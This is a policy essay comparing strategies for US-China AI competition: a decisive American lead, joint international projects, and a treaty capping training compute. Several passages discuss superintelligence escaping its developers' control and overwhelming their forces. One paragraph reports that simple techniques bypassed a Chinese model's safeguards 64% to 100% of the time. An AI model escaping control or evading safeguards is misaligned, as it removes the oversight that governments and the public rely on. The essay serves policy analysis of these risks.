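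Amodei's company, Anthropic, returned to the subject in *2028* (May 2026), which presents two scenarios. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead still growing. In the second, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, China puts AI to use faster, and Chinese firms sell cheap systems around the world. To bring about the first, Anthropic wants the US government to stop Chinese companies from smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, to promote exports of American AI, and to deter "distillation attacks", in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model.

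Anthropic's position keeps much of the 2024 strategy: democracies should lead, deny China chips, and negotiate from strength. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In its first scenario, the American lead also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

But little of the bargain remains. Anthropic names no terms for China and does not say when to offer them. It also objects to calling the competition a "race", because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If nobody ever conclusively wins, the United States never reaches the point at which Aschenbrenner would have it make China an offer, and it has to defend its lead indefinitely.

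The more modest goal, a lead of a year or two, could be useful without making China defenceless. Anthropic worries that companies in a close race would skip safety measures and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from much of what it recommends. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, questions Anthropic's urgency. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the article asks why the date has moved to 2028.

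The full strategy, which ends in a bargain, works only if the United States can gain a large lead and protect it from theft, and if China waits while the lead grows. It also requires the United States to keep its word once nobody can challenge it.

### How large the lead is

The most recent measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, 2026, Kimi scored 337 on an index of AI progress, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, because by this method it grows by a day every day until a better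 open-weight model appears.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months in general capability during the first part of 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that figure for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

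These figures may overstate China's lag, because the best Chinese model may not be open. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be moving toward keeping their best models private. The figures may also understate the lag, because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a leading American company could have something much stronger in-house. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

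According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. However, the location of chips is an imperfect guide to who uses them. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

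China is only a few months behind despite having about a seventh of the compute. Anthropic says Chinese companies have talented staff but stay close through smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest another explanation in *Against racing to AGI*. They cite work on diminishing returns suggesting that each further advance at the frontier takes more resources, while a follower can catch up with fewer and learn from the leader's models. Better enforcement could widen the gap to a year or two if Anthropic is right, but it would help less if catching up is simply easier than leading. Both explanations could be partly true, and the present figures can't distinguish between them because the United States has not yet closed the loopholes.

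The lead at the end of 2026 is too small by Aschenbrenner's own standard. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and that the leader might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. A country with a three-month lead would be three months behind after such a pause.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a short lead could still matter a great deal during a recursion. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. Aschenbrenner thinks that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, and that the first far superhuman systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. More chips would also help the leader by letting it run more AI researchers at once.

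But despite the extra progress, diplomats would still have three months to negotiate, and engineers would have the same three months to check whether the new systems were safe. A recursion therefore makes a short lead more valuable as a weapon, but not much more useful for the careful bargaining that is supposed to follow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether being one step ahead would ever bring dominance. In their example, a country at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The larger the required lead, the more the strategy depends on recursive self-improvement to create it quickly.

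### Keeping the lead from thieves

Aschenbrenner agrees with his critics about how easily the United States could lose its lead. In 2024 he considered it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories. He thought a laboratory's most important ideas could be explained in an hour-long phone call, and that Chinese engineers were skilled enough to use them. He also thought China could steal a finished model that does AI research and use it to start its own recursive self-improvement, with fewer precautions. He expected crucial discoveries to leak within 12 to 24 months and wanted the laboratories to lock down before then.

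That period ended in mid-2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced states. They doubted that a company could reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, does not require stealing the weights. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. Because companies make money by selling access to their models, competitors can copy some of a model's capabilities even when its weights are secure. A company could keep its strongest systems for internal use, but outsiders would then know less about how far ahead it was.

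Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China will keep pace if it can steal American research, and will have a stronger reason to attack if better security prevents the theft. Partial theft might leave China behind without making it desperate. But Aschenbrenner wants a decisive lead, and a government that expected to lose everything would have reason to be desperate.

### Whether China would wait

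In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Katzke and Futerman observed at the time that the idea had not significantly changed American policy, which sought a general technological advantage over China.

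Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of plan a monopoly strategy. They describe a compound in the American desert, full of the country's AI chips and staffed by leading researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to provoke sabotage. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating the work in one place for security would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Even the original Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union.

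Katzke and Futerman allow three ways in which the United States might avoid a serious risk of war:

- **China does not understand what superintelligence would mean.** Then, they argue, the United States has no Chinese project to race against.
- **The United States hides how far it has got.** They think this unlikely, because a rival can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
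- **China believes it can win.** Then it has less reason to attack, but the race must be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Aschenbrenner has an answer to the first. He expected China to "wake up" to AGI eventually, so the United States could build its lead while China was still slow to react. The Chinese doubts about language models that Delaney describes would work in his favor. But it is hard to keep China slow to react while publishing essays about military superiority over it, and Katzke and Futerman point out that such essays give China and Russia good reason to worry.

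He thinks the wait would be dangerous, with "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least initially. He notes that some observers expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan around 2027, when he expected AGI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and he compares the situation to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium lay in Berlin. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

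In Anthropic's first scenario, the American advantage is so overwhelming that it deters aggression. That may be right once the advantage exists, but the danger comes earlier, while the lead is growing and China can still act to stop it.

China might race only if the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way. They cited research that found no evidence in China's public statements or known investments that it was pursuing one. An American sprint could persuade Chinese leaders that they had to sprint too. Aschenbrenner would reply that China's restraint could end at any time, and that the United States would then have a smaller lead if it had waited for proof that China was racing.

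### Winning and losing control

Even if all four premises hold, the strategy could still fail if the winner cannot control its AGI. This is the physicist Max Tegmark's main objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei. He writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the contest over AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He challenges the companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejects the excuse that such a plan must stay secret, since a company that lost the race would still want the winner's system to be safe.

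Katzke and Futerman raise a similar worry without estimating how likely an accident is. The case for racing depends on an AI that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power. If it escaped control, it could overwhelm its owner's forces too. The case also depends on very fast progress, since otherwise rivals would keep up. But faster progress leaves less time to develop methods of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many of those researchers also work on detecting danger, which does little good if nobody is willing to stop when they find it.

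Aschenbrenner shares the fear, and it is one of his reasons for wanting a two-year lead. The leader could "cash in" some of that time by slowing down or moving computing power to safety research. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similarly capable Chinese model appeared about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

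The episode supports both sides, because Anthropic used its lead for safety but the lead soon ended. Finding and fixing software bugs is also familiar work, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence controllable.

Tegmark proposes that each country push ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and forbid AGI until its developers can prove it safe. Regulators already set numerical safety limits in other industries, such as a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. This requires both governments to believe that AGI is uncontrollable, because a government that trusted its own engineers to control it would see the other's caution as a chance to get ahead.

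A commenter on Tegmark's post suggests that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this choice with an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the choice. Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement could do that, while Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could.

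### Whether the winner would keep its word

Aschenbrenner's offer is a promise about how the United States would behave once it no longer had to consider China's views. He argues that a dictator must not have superintelligence because "it will be difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use its power, but Chinese leaders could apply the same warning to Washington.

His answer is to trust American institutions, which divide power and tolerate disagreement. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would undermine those institutions. If it gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, it would give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup much easier. China would then be relying on a promise from a government that might be overthrown. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also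 calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's political systems are mature enough to handle so much power.

How much China would need to trust the offer depends on what it could get by refusing. If a kept promise were worth 70 to China, a broken one nothing, and sabotaging the American project 40, China should accept only if it thinks the promise has more than about a 57% chance of being kept. If the United States raised the value of a kept promise to 90, that threshold would fall to about 44%. If China could no longer sabotage anything, refusing would be worth very little, and it would accept almost any promise.

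Aschenbrenner proposes making the offer once the American lead is decisive, and he expects China to sign because it would have no other choice. An agreement signed only for that reason would be a poor guarantee of peace, especially since nothing in it would hold the United States to its side. An American offer is easier to believe while China can still do enough damage to punish a broken promise. That favors making the offer earlier than Aschenbrenner proposes, before the lead is decisive.

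## A joint international project

Under Aschenbrenner's offer, China would have to trust a promise that the United States makes after it has won. A joint project would give China, and any other country that joined, a share in the AI itself. Governments that jointly pay for the most advanced AI, sit on its board and hold pieces of the key to it need less trust in each other's later intentions. They also have less reason to race, because their main competitor is now a partner.

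The published versions disagree most about what should happen to AI development outside the joint project. Some would make the project the only legal one in the world, while others would open a shared laboratory and let national and company laboratories keep operating. Others propose a club that the United States would found with its allies and that other countries could join later. Several other kinds of proposal include elements of a joint project. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff they describe to end with states jointly supervising a slow recursion, Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of the halt they propose, and *Introducing Plan A* would have the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips.

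### One project and a ban on the rest

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Nobody else would be allowed to train a model above a compute limit. They suggested 10²⁴ operations, the figure Scher and colleagues later chose. Cloud companies would refuse jobs above the limit, and governments would check each other's enforcement. Members would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

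The laboratory would advance in small steps rather than try to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible. Its researchers would begin at the level of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and try to reach the same ability with a design that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would build something slightly more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Medical discoveries would be easy to share because passing one on to another country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later and bring large profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to divide these profits equitably but give no formula.

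Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead the first group. Many countries would take part in the ban, but only a few selected experts would do the most sensitive research, so membership would not guarantee a place for a country's scientists. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the proposal is politically feasible.

Andrea Miotti, one of the three, later proposed that the ban come before the laboratory. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and co-authors published in 2024, begins with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then adds international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. In an interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti describes one of these institutions, a laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development), which would work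 alongside an inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). GUARD could do more advanced research than the law allowed companies to do, and would share the results with member countries after proving them safe.

GUARD is partly meant to encourage countries to sign the agreement. The interviewer asked why a country such as Nigeria should do so if its economy could grow faster outside it, and Miotti pointed to the results that GUARD would share. A tool that designs medicines can also design pathogens, so the interviewer asked whether Nigeria would really receive it. Miotti accepted that misuse would remain a problem and suggested releasing some results only to member governments. Security officials might therefore withhold the most valuable results from the countries with the most to gain from sharing.

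The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would base restrictions on risk, rather than reserving all AI development above a single compute limit for a joint laboratory. Companies could keep building lower-risk systems, some of them under licence. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed.

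### A shared laboratory beside national ones

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They shared the cost of instruments that few of them could afford alone. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, and its members still run their own physics laboratories.

"CERN for AI" has come to mean many different things. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage lists questions the phrase leaves open, including which countries would take part, how they would make decisions, and whether the project would absorb the existing companies. In the scenario he gives, a small but steadily growing coalition of companies and countries would first build chips and data centres secure enough to keep out the best-resourced states. It would then agree on a safety plan, and only after that build AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute distilled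 versions around the world. He puts security first because pooling everyone's best methods in an insecure project would make them easier to steal.

Brundage's scenario does not depend on a worldwide ban, because he expects the project to get so far ahead that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. The project would then not have to rush. The plan therefore needs a large lead, like the strategies of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, but a group would hold it. If China stayed outside, it would still face a project intended to get far ahead of it.

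More modest versions have support in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes up a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and recommends a research body to build trustworthy AI. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange access to the best models so that researchers could compare their safety. Its treaty status would also protect it from political pressure.

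*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety, and that the version that would help, in which all the companies pause and merge, is unrealistic. It recommends a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate. The objection is strong against a purely European laboratory, which might do good research without changing what the United States or China did. Brundage avoids the problem of catching up by including the leading companies, but bringing them in is also the hardest part of his plan. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has worked out a detailed proposal that fits the interests of companies and governments.

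### A coalition on the Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a precedent from the space race. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It chose instead to build one with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, partly to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union could. The partners signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and by 1969 their satellites covered every inhabited continent.

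The United States began with about 60% of the votes in the organisation, Intelsat, but important decisions also required at least another 12.5% of the votes from its partners. The partners accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. The Soviet Union set up a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small.

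Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would ban frontier training outside the project.

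Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and countries that kept the rules would hold 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but the companies would get no votes. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

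The founders' consent is the real check on the United States. If only the founders' shares carried votes at the start, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78%, which is more than two thirds without any ally. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree. But the draft treaty at the end of the same document includes only the two-thirds vote, so under that wording the allies might have no say. This may be an oversight, since the draft is a sketch whose details are, by its own account, probably wrong.

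China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as one. It could join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But even if China bought the entire 23%, the founders could outvote it whenever they agreed. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and about 1% of the profits, because half of the reserved 10% goes to countries by population. If it kept training frontier models, members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

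Forethought argues that even a small fraction of the profits from AGI could be enormous. That may persuade a country without its own AGI project, such as New Zealand, but China, whose models are a few months behind the American ones, would be giving up its project in exchange for money and a promise. The promise is much like the one Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make.

| | MAGIC | Brundage's CERN for AI | Forethought's Intelsat for AGI |
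|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country, perhaps starting with the United States and China | A growing group of companies and countries | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies |
| Votes | No voting rule | Left open in his definition | By investment, with extra consent for major decisions |
| Model weights | In one facility without internet access, perhaps in Singapore | In data centres secure against the strongest states | Encrypted, with parts held by each founder |
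| Benefits | Discoveries for all members, profits divided "equitably" | Distilled models for the whole world | Profits by investment, plus 10% of shares for countries that keep the rules |
| China | Inside, possibly as a leader | Left open | Invited, but not as a founder |

Other governments could also build a project without either superpower. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", mainly in Europe, could pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people from other countries who work in the United States and might not want to return. But even a plausible threat to build such a project would help these countries bargain for more than a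 15% share in an American one.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The closest precedent for an exclusive project dates from 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, an American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then have a simpler job, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposed ban on large training runs outside MAGIC would simplify inspection in the same way.

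Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added automatic punishment for violators, which they could not veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first and that the countries set up controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority, and it did not want foreigners inspecting its industry.

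In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign page that takes the plan as its model, says it nearly succeeded. The vote makes the plan look closer to success than it was, since it could not work without the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about how sincere the American and Soviet governments were. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb.

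Guerreschi now leads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, but most of the obstacles to the original plan remain. One is that someone has to stop first. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries beginning with their own moratoriums, which would address Gromyko's complaint but require Americans to give up their lead before China has promised anything. Forethought's voting rules would revive the dispute over the veto, because they would make China a permanent minority, as the Soviet Union was in 1946. China would also have to reveal far more about its laboratories than it does now.

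The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to trade in 1946, whereas China has AI models not far behind the best, so China can bargain for more and has more to lose. Superintelligence might also act against the government that built it, which neither side in 1946 expected of its own bombs. If the US and Chinese governments came to believe that they might lose control of superintelligence, each would have a reason to accept a joint project even if it expected to win the race.

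### When a member leaves

British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the joint project. The scientists still had the knowledge they had gained, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, although Hausenloy and colleagues cite the project as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret.

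Under the proposal, MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and clauses forbidding similar work after they leave. These terms might restrain a scientist who wanted to start a company, but they would do little if the scientist's own government had withdrawn from the treaty and wanted the knowledge, because that government would be responsible for punishing the breach.

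Brundage would divide up the project's secrets so that no defector knew the whole method. He recommends only a trial, since engineers who cannot see each other's work may build worse systems and outsiders may trust the project less. If dividing the secrets proves impractical, he would rely on restricting access to compute. A country that left with all the ideas would still need enough chips to use them, and the remaining members could refuse to sell it any. That would stop Canada more easily than China, which makes some of its own chips. Like any limit on compute, it would also weaken as algorithms improved.

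The United States would be the most dangerous member to lose, because under Forethought's plan half of the data centres would be on American soil and the company building the AI would probably be American. The plan therefore splits the encrypted weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Cryptographers know how to split a key this way. But chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model, so once the founders had agreed to switch it on, the protection would depend mainly on who controlled the data centre.

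For that reason the plan also gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The switches could prevent a seizure if they still worked after American soldiers had taken over the site. Engineers would have to demonstrate this before the allies could rely on them. The allies could also stop supplying chipmaking equipment, but this would take time to hurt a country that already had its chips. In 2025, Forethought listed as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

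### When members disagree about its purpose

If the project succeeds, a member government might ask the new system to identify the organisers of a street protest. Some members would want it to refuse, and others would regard a refusal as foreign interference. Under many of the proposals, the AI should follow "human values", but this would not settle the dispute because the members disagree about values.

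MAGIC would postpone the dispute over political rights by starting with narrow scientific tools, since countries can share a cancer drug without agreeing on those rights. But its later systems would do much of the world's work, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would decide what those systems may do. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* at least suggests a council for political decisions and a way to settle disputes.

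Forethought's proposal makes the AI's basic values one of the major decisions and would forbid the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This might work among nine friendly democracies. If China joined, the founders could give the system values that Beijing rejected, while a unanimity rule would let either side block the project. Unhappy Intelsat members could eventually launch their own satellites, as several regional groups did. Members of an exclusive AI project could not start a rival one, so losing a vote would matter much more.

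Governments might find it easier to agree on what the system must refuse to do. Both Washington and Beijing could want it to refuse to attack a member or to help anyone overthrow a member's government. Each government could then adapt a copy for domestic use, which fits Brundage's plan to distribute distilled models. The copies would have to be too weak for a government to use them to start its own recursive self-improvement, and each member would want to be sure the others' copies had the same limits.

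### Power, secrecy and speed

Anyone who took over a laboratory with a monopoly on superintelligence would gain extraordinary power. *Taking control* (2023) expects MAGIC to give the world "democratic oversight", but without a voting rule it is unclear what that would mean. Forethought counts concentrated power among its main doubts about a joint project, at least in comparison with well-regulated private companies. It replies that each member of a coalition would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, so a coalition is safer than one government acting alone. This argument is strongest when the members are roughly equal, but in Forethought's plan one member has most of the votes and half the computers.

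*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a plan that would leave more power with national governments. The plan would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites, which the member states could shut down together. In extreme cases, a single state could intervene alone. This would make it harder to use the laboratory to impose tyranny, but it would also bring back MAIM's risk of false alarms.

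The secrecy needed to protect the laboratory's methods from theft could also make countries outside the project suspect the worst. Brundage warns that too much secrecy would intensify the competition that the project is supposed to end. He would guard the weights closely but make public who can change the AI's goals, protect whistleblowers, and have outsiders test the security. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that gathering safety research in one place could slow it down, because separate groups try different ideas. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though each additional site would also need guarding.

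Critics worry that the project would move too slowly or too quickly. Forethought concedes that a committee of governments might be so slow that a rival overtook it. It would therefore give the United States control of routine decisions and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it for a lead that would let the project pause later. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might disagree, because the larger runs would come first and the pause would depend on a future vote. MAGIC would instead wait, for years if necessary, until its researchers could prove the next step safe.

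Setting up the project would take time too. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions, one of them an American-led partnership with allies, and expects that building them may take years or decades. Intelsat took only two years, but its founders were friendly, and the United States kept the talks away from the UN partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. Forethought's treaty would also be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat in 1973, after a decade in which everyone had expected its lead to shrink. If AGI made the American lead grow instead, the United States' partners would be renegotiating when they had the least bargaining power.

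## A treaty that halts development

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 would bar anyone from building superintelligence until developers know how to do so safely. Most plans for a joint project, by contrast, would still end with somebody building it. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, gather most AI chips in places that inspectors can visit, and forbid research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

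Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. An earlier version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The November draft keeps most of that treaty's articles but gives control to the United States and China.

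### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation went into it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards may be too late. So the draft counts operations:

- **Above 10²²**, a developer must report the training run in advance, submit the code, open the data to supervised review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
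- **Above 10²³**, nobody may do further training ("post-training") on a model that existed before the agreement.
- **Above 10²⁴**, nobody may train a model at all, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The middle limit applies to existing models that can no longer be withdrawn. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people use these models and make small adjustments to them, but not improve them substantially.

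Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The chip limit is meant to make the training limits hard to break in secret. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. The last row of this table uses Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training runs of 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations:

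| Operations | Significance | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | Limit for further training of older models | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Limit for all training | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest training runs of 2025 | 2,500 years | 5 months |

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. They assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that makes the chips about twice as fast. A violator with half a million dollars could therefore reach the banned level in two years on unmonitored hardware. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* offers only the reassurance that such a long run would be unprecedented and "might be detected".

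The largest training runs of 2025 used 500 times as much computation as the proposed limit, and a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI counts about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, that were trained on more than ten times the limit by 2025.

MIRI doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It sets the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and it compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff. The low limit also allows for a year or two of improvement in algorithms before any agreement takes effect. MIRI admits that even this limit is a gamble, because 10²⁴ operations might be enough to produce a superintelligence.

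### Why the draft bans research

A limit on computation alone would not stay effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about a week what once took them five years. In less than six years, a training run at the legal limit would match the largest runs of 2025 in capability.

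The true rate may be much faster. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggested that "catch-up" progress might reduce the computation needed to reproduce existing capabilities by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, developers within the legal limit could match the 2025 frontier in about a year and a half. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the slower rate.

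The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips and new ways to make them. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or help with. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Developers doing monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

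Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft's notes suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

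This is very intrusive, and Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about it. They point out that governments have restricted science before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the principles of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

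The nuclear comparison also makes restricting research look easier than it is. Few people need to know how to build a bomb, but a technique that halves the cost of training a medical model may work just as well on a general one. Officials would have to decide thousands of such cases while companies pressed them to be lenient. Still, the drafters have good reason to restrict research. If algorithms keep improving at anywhere near 60-fold a year, a treaty that limits only computation would be obsolete within a few years of taking effect.

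### Who decides

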